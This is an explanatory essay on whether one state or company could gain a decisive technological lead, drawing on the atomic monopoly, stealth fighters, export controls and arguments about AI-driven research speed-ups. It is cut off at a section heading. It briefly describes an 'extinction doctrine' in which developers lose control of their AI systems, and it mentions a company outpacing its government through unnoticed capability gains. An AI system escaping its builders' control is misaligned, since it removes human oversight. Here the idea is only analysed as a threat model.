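# Whether One State or Company Could Gain a Decisive Technological Lead, and What Limits It

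## What a decisive technological lead is and what stands in its way

A decisive technological lead is an advantage in technology so large that the state, bloc or company holding it could dominate all the others. The question of whether anyone could gain one came up in the 1940s, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Today it comes up mostly over artificial intelligence (AI), where the United States leads and China follows. People who think such a lead is possible usually think it would come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do. Skeptics answer that scientific knowledge spreads, that every leader depends on foreign suppliers, and that a rival with nuclear weapons can retaliate.

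### What the term covers

The idea's usual name, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages" that would let its holder "achieve complete world domination". The definition concerns what the holder could do, so a government might have the advantage and still leave its neighbours alone. The level required also changes over time. According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now.

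A market lead is much smaller than a decisive technological lead. According to Segal's essay *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips in May 2025, and China had about 15 percent. China kept building its own models despite the fivefold American lead.

Military superiority is also not enough for a decisive lead. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, imagines a United States that would eventually win a war against China and its partners but suffer sizable losses, and does not count this as decisive. The same essay cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was stronger by every measure and still failed. But the invasion of Iraq did remove the government, and the United States held back most of its destructive power in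 all three wars, so these cases show the limits of what it was willing to do as much as what it was able to do. Mateusz in effect adds a condition to Bostrom's definition, that the winner can impose its will at an "acceptable moral cost", which makes a decisive lead even harder to achieve.

A state can deter others without dominating them. Britain, whose nuclear weapons are all on submarines, can make an attack on itself ruinous for a far larger country, but it does not dominate other countries. Dominating others requires being able to threaten them while being safe from whatever they can do in return.

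### The chain a leader must complete

To get from a laboratory result to domination, a leader has to do four things:

1. Gain a lead over the follower, the state, bloc or company trying to catch up.
2. Keep the lead while knowledge spreads.
3. Turn it into fielded capability, meaning weapons, factories or software that work outside the laboratory.
4. Escape retaliation when it uses that capability, or threatens to.

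Some people expect AI to carry its owner through all four. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the "dominance doctrine". At some point, on this view, AI systems do most of the work of AI research. Progress then depends on how good a developer's existing systems are, so whoever crosses that threshold first, even by a little, pulls further ahead each month. (The usual name for this feedback is an intelligence explosion. A related idea, decisive economic advantage, is a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore balance.) The leader then has its systems design drone swarms, missile defences and cyberattacks that could disable a rival's means of retaliating. Finally, it neutralises its rivals while losing little itself. This view assumes that the builders stay in control of their systems.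 A second camp, whose view Amadori and colleagues call the "extinction doctrine", accepts most of the forecast but denies that the builders would stay in control, in which case the leader would gain nothing.

Each step is disputed. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, assumes for the sake of argument that one country builds AGI, but holds that this "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The system would have to do specific valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives.

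Suppose a leader and a follower each need three years to turn a discovery into weapons, and the leader makes the discovery nine months earlier. Only the leader will have the weapons for nine months, but the follower, having made the same discovery, will have had more than two years to prepare before that period begins. If AI shortened the three years to a few weeks, the follower would lose most of this warning.

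The four links are not independent, since an AI good enough to widen its own lead might also be good at running factories and finding submarines. Multiplying their odds could therefore understate the chance of completing the chain, which would be about 6 percent if the links were independent and each had even odds. Someone who believes in a very fast intelligence explosion should put the chance well above what multiplication gives, while a skeptic could doubt any of the four links.

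In the late Cold War, the United States had a technological lead over the Soviet Union but could not dictate terms to it, because it could not count on destroying the Soviet nuclear forces first. In January 1987 a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that the United States and its allies were five to ten years ahead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. The United States had built much of that lead into aircraft, submarines and missiles. Yet in 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had roughly a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo, according to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, perhaps partly because its economy lagged, but not because of an American ultimatum.

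The evidence on these links comes from histories of earlier leads, growth theory, a simulation of two competing economies, documented leaks, measurements of present gaps, trade restrictions, engineering assessments of nuclear forces, and strategic theory. None of it settles the question alone. No past technology did its own research, models' results depend on their assumptions, measurements cover only existing systems, and engineers can't test what a government would do in the last hour before a nuclear war.

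### What can leave a country

Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its originator to others, reduces a lead, but "technology" covers several things that spread at different speeds. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) is still a good guide to the differences. A task force under J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, and ranked 17 ways know-how could reach the Soviet bloc. Turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, ranked at the top along with licences that included extensive teaching, while sales literature and trade exhibits ranked at the bottom.

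Published principles spread fastest, since anyone who can follow the paper has them. Their share of a lead varies by field. The task force found that in jet engines the fundamental science was already largely public, and the American advantage lay in design and development. For language models, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that algorithmic improvements shared by all developers raised the efficiency of computing by a factor of 7.5 over the period it covers. Methods particular to one developer made up to a 61-fold difference in the computing needed to reach a given ability, and the computing power behind frontier models grew nearly 5,000-fold. The part that spreads by publication was therefore the smallest of the three, and the largest was computing power, which depends on machines and the money to buy them rather than on knowledge.

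A design, such as a set of blueprints, specifies what to build but usually leaves out the reasons behind it and the alternatives that failed. For a simple product, that may be enough. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, contrast imperial Germany, which built a battleship comparable to the British Dreadnought, with present-day China, which struggled to bring its jet fighters up to the American standard. They attribute the difference to modern weapons having become so complex that copying them no longer saves much time or money.

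The blueprints leave out tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice rather than from documents. It is slow to teach, but a new employer gains it as soon as someone who has it changes jobs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) explains that the law does little to stop this, because trade-secret rules do not cover an employee's general skill and experience. The same article cites research showing that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. Many of them worked abroad, so know-how could flow into or out of China.

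A country with the right machines can make a product without knowing how to build the machines. The Defense Science Board worried most about "keystone" equipment, the one special tool that completes a production line whose other parts anyone can buy. A firm or country that makes such equipment and cannot soon be replaced is a chokepoint supplier. It can refuse the next order, and the buyer may struggle to get spare parts.

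Access to a finished system comes last. The task force thought that selling a product gave away little, because taking it apart rarely reveals how to manufacture it. Executives of companies that sold such products held most of the seats on its subcommittees, so they stood to benefit from this finding, though the separate industry groups reached it independently. Access can still be valuable. Project Glasswing let a small group of large American firms use a frontier AI model to find software flaws, on terms that barred Chinese and Russian firms. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compared the two groups and found that the firms with access roughly doubled the number of latent flaws they removed, relative to those without. The firms with access learned nothing about building such a model, and the provider could withdraw their access.

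AI fits the 1976 scheme badly in one respect, because a trained model is a file that can be copied easily, while a jet engine is hard to copy even with an example to examine. Anyone who obtains the file and has enough chips can run the model. When Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outsiders built a family of other models on it. A customer without the file can still train a new model on the old one's outputs, a technique called distillation. Neither method gives the copier the know-how to build the next generation, so the leader keeps that advantage but loses exclusive use of the product.

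The Defense Science Board called technological lead time "extremely perishable" because the leader advances only by its own efforts, while the follower also gains from technology that diffuses to it. It made an exception for breakthroughs that depart from current practice, since few people understand them at first and their owners recognize their value. A follower needs competent people, money and an industrial base to absorb outside technology. China has these in AI, but most countries do not.

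### Nuclear retaliation

Even a leader that kept its secrets would face the weapons its rivals already have. Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act because it would lose more than it would gain. Between nuclear powers, deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. The number of warheads therefore matters less than how many would survive. Counterforce means trying to eliminate an enemy's second-strike capability by attacking its nuclear forces rather than its cities.

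Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who have both worked on technology and national security, discussed deterrence in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They argue that once both sides can retaliate, the outcome of a dispute depends less on which side is stronger than on which cares enough to risk war. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot force Russia to give way on matters Russia considers vital. Deterrence limits how far a stronger state can coerce a rival, but it leaves plenty of room for sanctions, proxy wars and pressure on smaller matters.

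Governments protect their weapons by hardening them, hiding them, or keeping so many, of such different types, that no attack could destroy them all. The main kinds of force combine these methods differently.

A silo is an underground concrete tube that holds one long-range missile. An enemy knows where the silos are, so their safety depends on how many there are and on each one's ability to withstand anything but a very close hit. The United States has about 400 missiles in silos.

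Mobile launchers and bombers survive by moving. Russia and China carry missiles on large trucks that can hide in tunnels or under bridges and netting. The United States has no such launchers because, according to Winter-Levy, the public would not accept nuclear weapons on the highways. Bombers face air defences that ballistic missiles do not, but a government can send them forward in a crisis where everyone can see them, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) lists as one of their main uses.

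Submarines are the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, the search area runs to tens of millions of square miles, and modern boats are quiet enough that they have occasionally collided with one another underwater. In September 2022, 981 of the 1,420 deployed American warheads were on submarines, by the counting rules of the arms treaty with Russia. With a dozen boats in service, that is an average of about eighty each, so an attacker who sank all but one would still face the loss of dozens of cities.

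A counterforce attack therefore has to work almost perfectly against all of these at once, on the first attempt. An attacker might instead cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the surviving missiles. Lieber and Press think better sensors and more accurate weapons have already made hiding and hardening less reliable. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead in AI could undo deterrence altogether.

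### Who the leader could be

A state is the obvious candidate for a decisive lead. It has armed forces that can use a technology, and it can order secrecy and pay for things that make no profit. Rivals also watch states more closely than they watch other actors.

An allied bloc controls more of the necessary suppliers. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the supply chain, deny chips to adversaries, reach "robust military superiority" and share AI's benefits with countries that join. Mateusz equates this with Bostrom's decisive advantage, which seems hasty because Amodei's plan ends with adversaries finding it better to accept a bargain, suggesting that they could still refuse. A bloc also has to stay united. In 1976, the Defense Science Board complained that some American allies saw less need for strict controls just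 as the profits from selling to the East were growing.

Companies are newer contenders for a decisive lead than states. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, Segal notes, against about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. The leading developers understand their systems better than regulators do, and could cut a weak state off from them in a dispute. But a company has no territory or nuclear deterrent of its own. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a project with a billion-dollar budget and reckoned that even a 10,000-fold rise in its productivity would leave it with a modest share of world output. Budgets have grown enormously since, which weakens that argument. It doesn't affect his other point, that a firm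 that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize anyone else's. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the American military was using the company's model in operations in Iran. A company could overcome its own government only through a jump in capability that officials failed to notice in time, and Christiano thought even that unlikely.

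## Historical cases: how long past technological leads lasted

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for 49 months, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. That monopoly is probably the closest one great power has come to a decisive lead over another. Historians know a good deal about how it ended because Russia opened many of the Soviet project's files in the 1990s.

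### How the Soviet Union caught up

Soviet physicists needed little help with the principles of the atomic bomb. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, recounts that Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton began writing papers on nuclear chain reactions in 1939. By 1941 they had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material. Their calculation built on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published openly in a Cambridge journal. Peierls and Otto Frisch used the same paper for the secret memorandum that started the British bomb effort, and they reached much the same answer.

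German physicists did worse with similar knowledge. Werner Heisenberg was still unclear about how much material a bomb needed when he heard about Hiroshima. In 1941 a colleague tested contaminated graphite and concluded that graphite would not work in a reactor. That left the Germans dependent on heavy water, which they could get only from one plant in Norway.

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published its own account of the atomic bomb project, written by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, traced what the censors removed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, kept the basic nuclear physics but cut the metallurgy, much of the chemistry, and everything on implosion, the method of setting off a bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. The report gave only two paragraphs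 to the plutonium works at Hanford, which had used a fifth of the project's resources. Groves reasoned that an average scientist could not repeat the metallurgy and chemistry without special materials, though Smyth admitted he was "not entirely clear" how to apply this test.

Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* calls the Smyth Report "brilliantly misleading" because it focused on the physics, which was the easier part of the work. Critics in 1945 worried instead that the report would help rivals, since it revealed which ways of making bomb material had worked and so let a follower skip some dead ends. Soviet translators certainly read it closely. The first edition mentioned that unforeseen by-products nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. The American editors cut that sentence from the second edition, but the Russian edition, which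 otherwise followed the second, kept it.

The most useful disclosure may have been the bombing of Hiroshima, which showed that an atomic bomb could work. According to a history from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, scientists already understood fission, the possibility of an explosive chain reaction and the principles behind every isotope separation method later used. They did not know whether a practical weapon could be built. Stalin made the bomb his highest priority two weeks after Hiroshima.

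Spies gave Soviet physicists information they could not deduce themselves. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. The Soviet government did nothing with it, partly because the German army was approaching Moscow and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. The more valuable material came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. He reported that plutonium atoms split spontaneously so often that the simplest kind of bomb, which fires one piece of fuel into another, would fail with plutonium. This was new to Soviet scientists, who had no plutonium to measure. Fuchs also described the implosion bomb in detail, and the first Soviet bomb was a copy of it.

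The United States was slow to learn how much of its nuclear research Soviet spies had stolen. Its codebreakers found proof of the theft only in September 1949, the month after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reported that historians had identified another spy, Oscar Seborer, who worked at Los Alamos and whose Soviet code name was Godsend.

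Stolen knowledge was awkward to use because Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic bomb project, could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. He presented it as suggestions in seminars, and they then did their own research (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). His suggestions gave him a reputation for remarkable intuition.

An article from the Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that the spying saved about two years, while other accounts put the figure at three to five. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built the bomb without it, but more slowly. The lower figure seems more plausible because the Soviet Union's most pressing shortage in August 1945 was uranium, and Fuchs's drawings could not have shortened the search for it. The Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough, and Groves claimed that December that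 the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in Soviet-occupied Germany. Kurchatov estimated that another find, a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, had saved a year on his first experimental reactor. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the project in some way, over half of them mining or looking for uranium.

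Even with the drawings, the Soviet crash programme took four years, whereas the Americans had needed less than three from the start of full-scale work in late 1942. The war had ruined the Soviet Union and killed some 26 or 27 million of its people, so the comparison isn't a fair test of how much copying helps. Kurchatov had promised a bomb by 1947. Problems with plutonium production, including a reactor that stood idle for a year, put the test well behind schedule, though it still shocked Washington.

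### Why the monopoly did not bring domination

The United States had very few bombs. The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, but the department's are probably more reliable because it is the successor to the agency that made the weapons.

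| Year | Bombs, official count | Total yield in megatons | Bombs, Gartner's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

About a month after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American air force asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. The stockpile passed 123 in 1949 and 466 in 1952, according to the official count.

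The early bombs were also poor weapons. *History of the Nuclear Stockpile* (Norris, Cochran and Arkin) describes the Mark III, the 1947 model, as too large and heavy, slow to assemble and weak in the tail. Tests in spring 1948 proved a new core that gave 75 percent more explosive power from the same material. The first mass-produced bomb, which used this improvement, went into production in March 1949. The Soviet test came five months later, so the United States lost its monopoly at about the time it was becoming able to fight a large atomic war.

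The estimates of time saved by espionage matter because the American stockpile was growing quickly. If the spies saved two years, the Soviet Union would otherwise have tested its first bomb in 1951, when the United States had 438 weapons. If they saved five years, the test would have come in 1954, when it had 1,703. With that many weapons, the American monopoly might have gone quite differently than it did.

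Stalin behaved as though the monopoly gave the United States little power over him. In June 1946 Washington offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy worldwide, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Later that year Stalin told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten "people with weak nerves". According to Holloway, Stalin expected no war soon, since the Americans were tired of war and sending their soldiers home. Holloway adds that Stalin thought any sign of weakness would invite more pressure.

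In June 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The United States, which had about fifty atomic bombs, supplied the city by air and sent B-29 bombers to Britain. B-29s had attacked Hiroshima, but none of the aircraft sent to Britain could carry an atomic bomb. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without gaining the city. He never had the supply planes shot down, perhaps partly because he feared the bomb. If so, the American nuclear monopoly helped the United States keep what it already held, but did not let it dictate to Stalin elsewhere.

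Some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. In the late 1940s, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In August 1950, after the monopoly had ended, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. NSC-68, a secret government strategy paper of April 1950, had already rejected a surprise attack because many Americans would find it morally repugnant and because it would probably fail. NSC-68 argued that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet government surrender and that Soviet armies could still overrun most of Europe and Asia.

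It is hard to tell which of these reasons did more to restrain the United States. If it was mainly the shortage of bombs and the size of the Red Army, a leader with a more powerful weapon might not be held back in the same way. If it was mainly moral reluctance, restraint would depend heavily on who the leader is.

### The hydrogen bomb

The American lead in hydrogen bombs was shorter, though its length depends on what one counts. President Truman decided to pursue the weapon on 31 January 1950, after months of argument set off by the Soviet test, according to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*. On 31 October 1952 the United States exploded "Mike", a two-stage device in which a fission bomb ignited a separate charge of fusion fuel. Its yield was 10.4 megatons, several hundred times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

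The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb with some fusion fuel in August 1953, nine months after the American Mike test. The first Soviet two-stage test came in late 1955, according to Burr's *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957*, so the American lead in that design lasted three years. But the Mike device was the size of a building, and no aircraft could carry it. Norris and colleagues record that the first American hydrogen bomb entered the stockpile on an emergency basis in February 1954. The United States therefore had a usable two-stage weapon for less than two years before the Soviet Union successfully tested one.

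The American lead in hydrogen bombs gave the United States less of an advantage than its earlier lead in fission bombs, even though hydrogen bombs were far more powerful. By then the Soviet Union had fission bombs of its own, so an attack risked nuclear retaliation, at least against America's allies in Europe.

### Weapons that were slow to copy

Both nuclear leads ended within five years, but MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that bomb design depends heavily on tacit knowledge. They drew on the record of how nuclear weapons spread and the recollections of people who designed them. They argued that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense be "uninvented". A later generation could build them again, but it would have to repeat much of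 the original trial and error. The Independent's account of their argument said this would be much harder than people commonly think.

Britain's experience fits. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and did not test one until October 1952. But a delay that looks like missing know-how could come from any of the other things a newcomer lacks. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, and organisations able to manage a huge construction project.

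Gilli and Gilli describe a better test of whether experience matters. Around 2000 the United States needed more of a warhead material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. Few records of the process existed, and nearly all the experts had retired or left. The Navy failed repeatedly and succeeded only after ten years of work and more than $90 million. The United States had the money, the laboratories and finished samples of the material, so the loss of know-how is the most likely explanation for the difficulty.

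Gilli and Gilli think this problem has grown as weapons have become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Parts must fit to fractions of a millimetre, and three screws standing an eighth of an inch too high can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Anyone copying such an aircraft therefore needs laboratories, test ranges and experienced workers that civilian industry does not have. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, and no one person understands the whole machine, so recruiting or kidnapping an engineer brings only a fraction of the knowledge.

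Their two main cases are a century apart. In 1906 Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship with turbines, long-range guns and two to three times the firepower of its predecessors. Germany had only slightly more than a decade of experience in building warships, and its navy had ignored reports about the new design since 1903, but it had comparable ships within three to five years. German firms were making good turbines by 1910 or 1911, and six inches of Krupp armour protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British plate. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets.

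The second case is China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, which entered service in 2005. In 2007, 2009 and 2011 Chinese hackers took some fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained the wreck of an older stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, and it bought foreign engines and radars to study. Between 2010 and 2015 it spent about $22 billion on developing a fighter engine. The resulting aircraft, the J-20, entered service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22. It was inferior to the F-22, with underpowered engines, flight-control problems and features at the sides and rear that made it easier to detect. The J-20 took roughly twenty years to develop, about as long as the F-22. Each J-20 cost an estimated $100 million to $120 million, against about $143 million for an F-22, so imitation saved at most 30 percent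 per plane.

The United States had trouble copying the F-22 too. It ended production in 2011, and a study commissioned in 2017 estimated that restarting it would cost about $10 billion, a quarter of the cost of the 194 additional aircraft under consideration.

Critics answered that engineering difficulty explains only part of China's lag. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) points to export controls and patent law, which would be unnecessary if nobody could copy the technology. It also points to the arms trade, through which countries legally acquire advanced weapons. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) with the history of stealth. A Soviet physicist published the underlying science in 1962, but American engineers used it to build a stealth aircraft, and the American lead lasted for decades. This is a strong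 reply about basic science, but it doesn't show how quickly China would have caught up with free access to Western engines and machine tools.

James Anderson, a former Pentagon official, believes theft did save China time and money on the J-20, according to The National Interest's *China's J-20 Stealth Fighter*. This fits the Gillis' evidence, since a programme that took twenty years might have taken thirty without the stolen data. The fighter may also be an unrepresentative case, because jet engines were the weakest part of China's aviation industry, while the Pentagon's 2021 report on China, quoted in MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), put the country "at, or near, the frontier of numerous advanced technologies". The Gillis' evidence ends in early 2019, and China has since fitted the J-20 with Chinese engines as standard and, in December 2024, flown two new tailless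 combat aircraft. The lead in stealth fighters was long, but it seems to have been shrinking.

### Buying the missing machine

A follower that cannot make a critical tool can sometimes buy it. During the Cold War, the United States tracked Soviet submarines by their sound. American submarines were much quieter, partly because of their carefully shaped propellers. The Soviet Union learned how to make such propellers with help from a spy ring run by John Walker, an American naval officer. But Soviet milling machines could not cut metal accurately enough to make them, as Gilli and Gilli note.

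In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold a Leningrad shipyard four large computer-controlled milling machines for about $17 million. Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the controllers. The sale broke export rules that Japan, Norway and the United States had agreed on, and the companies disguised the machines as a simpler model. The sale became a scandal in 1987, when members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol. Congress later imposed trade sanctions on both companies.

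American officials blamed the machines for a sharp drop in Soviet submarine noise that would cost billions of dollars to offset. Skeptics pointed out that Soviet submarines had started getting quieter in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived. Norwegian investigators also found that companies in other Western countries had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines earlier. Propellers are only one source of a submarine's noise, and better mountings for pumps and gears would have made submarines quieter even without the machines in Leningrad.

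The skeptics' dates are hard to dispute, so the sale probably sped up a change already under way. Still, the case shows how a lead can depend on companies with little reason to protect it. The spies' information was of limited use without a suitable machine, and the sellers saw the machine as an ordinary export.

### Commercial technology and the organisations that use it

Milling machines spread partly because civilian factories also want them. Horowitz (2018) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that technologies with commercial uses usually reach the world's armed forces faster than purely military ones. Companies sell them abroad, and foreign competitors can profit by imitating them. Railways let nineteenth-century armies mass troops faster than ever before, but merchants wanted them for freight, so dense networks soon covered many countries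 and no army kept an advantage in railways for long. Few countries have stealth technology, which has no civilian market and is expensive and very complex.

To gain a lead from a technology, a military has to reorganise itself around it as well as possess it. By the mid-nineteenth century every European power had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph. Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them, and its rivals then adapted. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but valued it mainly as a base for planes that would spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned it into a floating airfield and overtook the British. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

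Horowitz applied this to narrow AI, or systems built for particular tasks. If military AI stayed close to commercial AI, he argued, it would spread quickly and being first would bring little advantage. If the most important military uses needed specialised research, or if the computing cost more than most countries' companies could pay, the leaders would keep their advantage longer. Both possibilities have since partly come true, because AI is overwhelmingly a commercial technology but few companies can afford the computing behind the best models. Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, so the cost of training slows the spread of finished systems less than it slows the spread of the ability to build them.

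### How much so few cases can show

Four of these leads have reasonably clear dates: the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb, the all-big-gun battleship and the stealth fighter. They lasted from two or three years to more than twelve, and none of them let its owner dominate a rival great power. This is weak evidence, because even if every such lead had a one in four chance of proving decisive, and the cases were independent, all four would still fail about 32 percent of the time. The cases are not really independent, either, since the United States led in three of them and the Soviet Union followed in two.

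The sample also leaves out cases where technology did bring domination. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed some 10,000 opponents and lost about fifty men. European empires conquered much of Africa and Asia with advantages of this kind, often against states that lacked the industry to copy the weapons. Historians of great-power rivalry rarely count these wars, because the losers were not great powers. Excluding them biases the sample toward short leads, since a state usually counts as a great power only if it can keep up. The sample leaves out Britain's rise in the industrial revolution too, although that lead was longer and broader than any single weapon gave.

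These historical cases may not carry over to AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that major innovations change what makes a state powerful. Industrialisation raised the value of coal, steel and factories, while some older assets lost their importance. If AI makes skilled labour less important, some of the obstacles in these cases could weaken. The Soviet bomb project needed hundreds of thousands of workers, and China's engine makers needed decades of practice. An AI that could replace much of that labour and experience would help a leader turn its discoveries into weapons sooner, but a follower that obtained a similar system could use it to catch up.

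## Growth theory: when a small lead grows and when it shrinks

If AI made research much faster, a lead of a few months might be worth as much as the years-long leads of the past, when people did the research. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) made this argument about a future that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs ten to a hundred times faster.

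Kokotajlo claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He reasons that if a thirty-year lead was enough then, a three-year lead should be enough when progress is ten times faster, and a lead of under four months when it is a hundred times faster. He put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive advantage in such a future at 30 percent or more. His claim about thirty-year leads looks weaker for the period after 1945. The United States of 2005 could probably not have disarmed the Soviet Union of 1975, which had more than a thousand missiles in silos and others on submarines.

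Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead of twenty to thirty years can do. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he notes that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, yet the American-led coalition beat it in a hundred-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years would then give as large an advantage as the coalition had, and in a very fast intelligence explosion a few months might be enough. The Gulf War is a favourable example for his argument, because the coalition bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war and Iraq had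 no nuclear weapons.

### When faster progress shortens the lead

Suppose a leader is three months ahead when AI makes research ten times faster. If each side gets the speed-up from its own earlier work, the follower gets it three months after the leader. In those three months the leader makes thirty months of progress at the old pace, and it stays that far ahead for as long as both sides keep to the new pace. But if both sides speed up on the same day, perhaps because the methods are public, the leader is ahead by only its original three months of work, which the follower can now do in about nine days.

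Kokotajlo at first overlooked the second possibility. He later called his original argument wrong, because a lead shrinks in calendar time when everyone speeds up together. He argued that if a project makes a tenth of its advances itself and takes the rest from public research, keeping a three-year lead through a tenfold speed-up would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years was in the twentieth century. He still thought a decisive advantage was likely if about 30 percent of the important research took place inside one company.

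The argument therefore depends on how much the leader can keep to itself. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, because they depend on people, who would work at the same speed as before. If a follower needs a year to steal and understand a design while the leader progresses at ten times the normal speed, the design will by then be ten years behind at the normal rate of progress. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thinks an AI project could do better, because it would have far fewer places to leak from than a whole economy.

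Secrecy also costs money. DeepMind was losing something like a billion dollars a year when Kokotajlo wrote, and its parent company kept paying, so he thought a project could survive for years without selling what it had learned. Paul Christiano disagreed, though Kokotajlo had borrowed his forecast of a faster Industrial Revolution. Christiano argued that in an economy growing that fast, a company that sold nothing would soon be poor compared with rivals that reinvested their revenue. A government could avoid this problem by taxing the whole economy to pay for a secret project. A company could sell the use of its AI while hiding the methods, as Google does with its search engine, but customers could still copy some of the AI's abilities by training their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation.

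These calculations cover only research. A leader with thirty months' worth of new designs still has to build them, and construction may speed up less than research does.

### A model in which the larger economy pulls away

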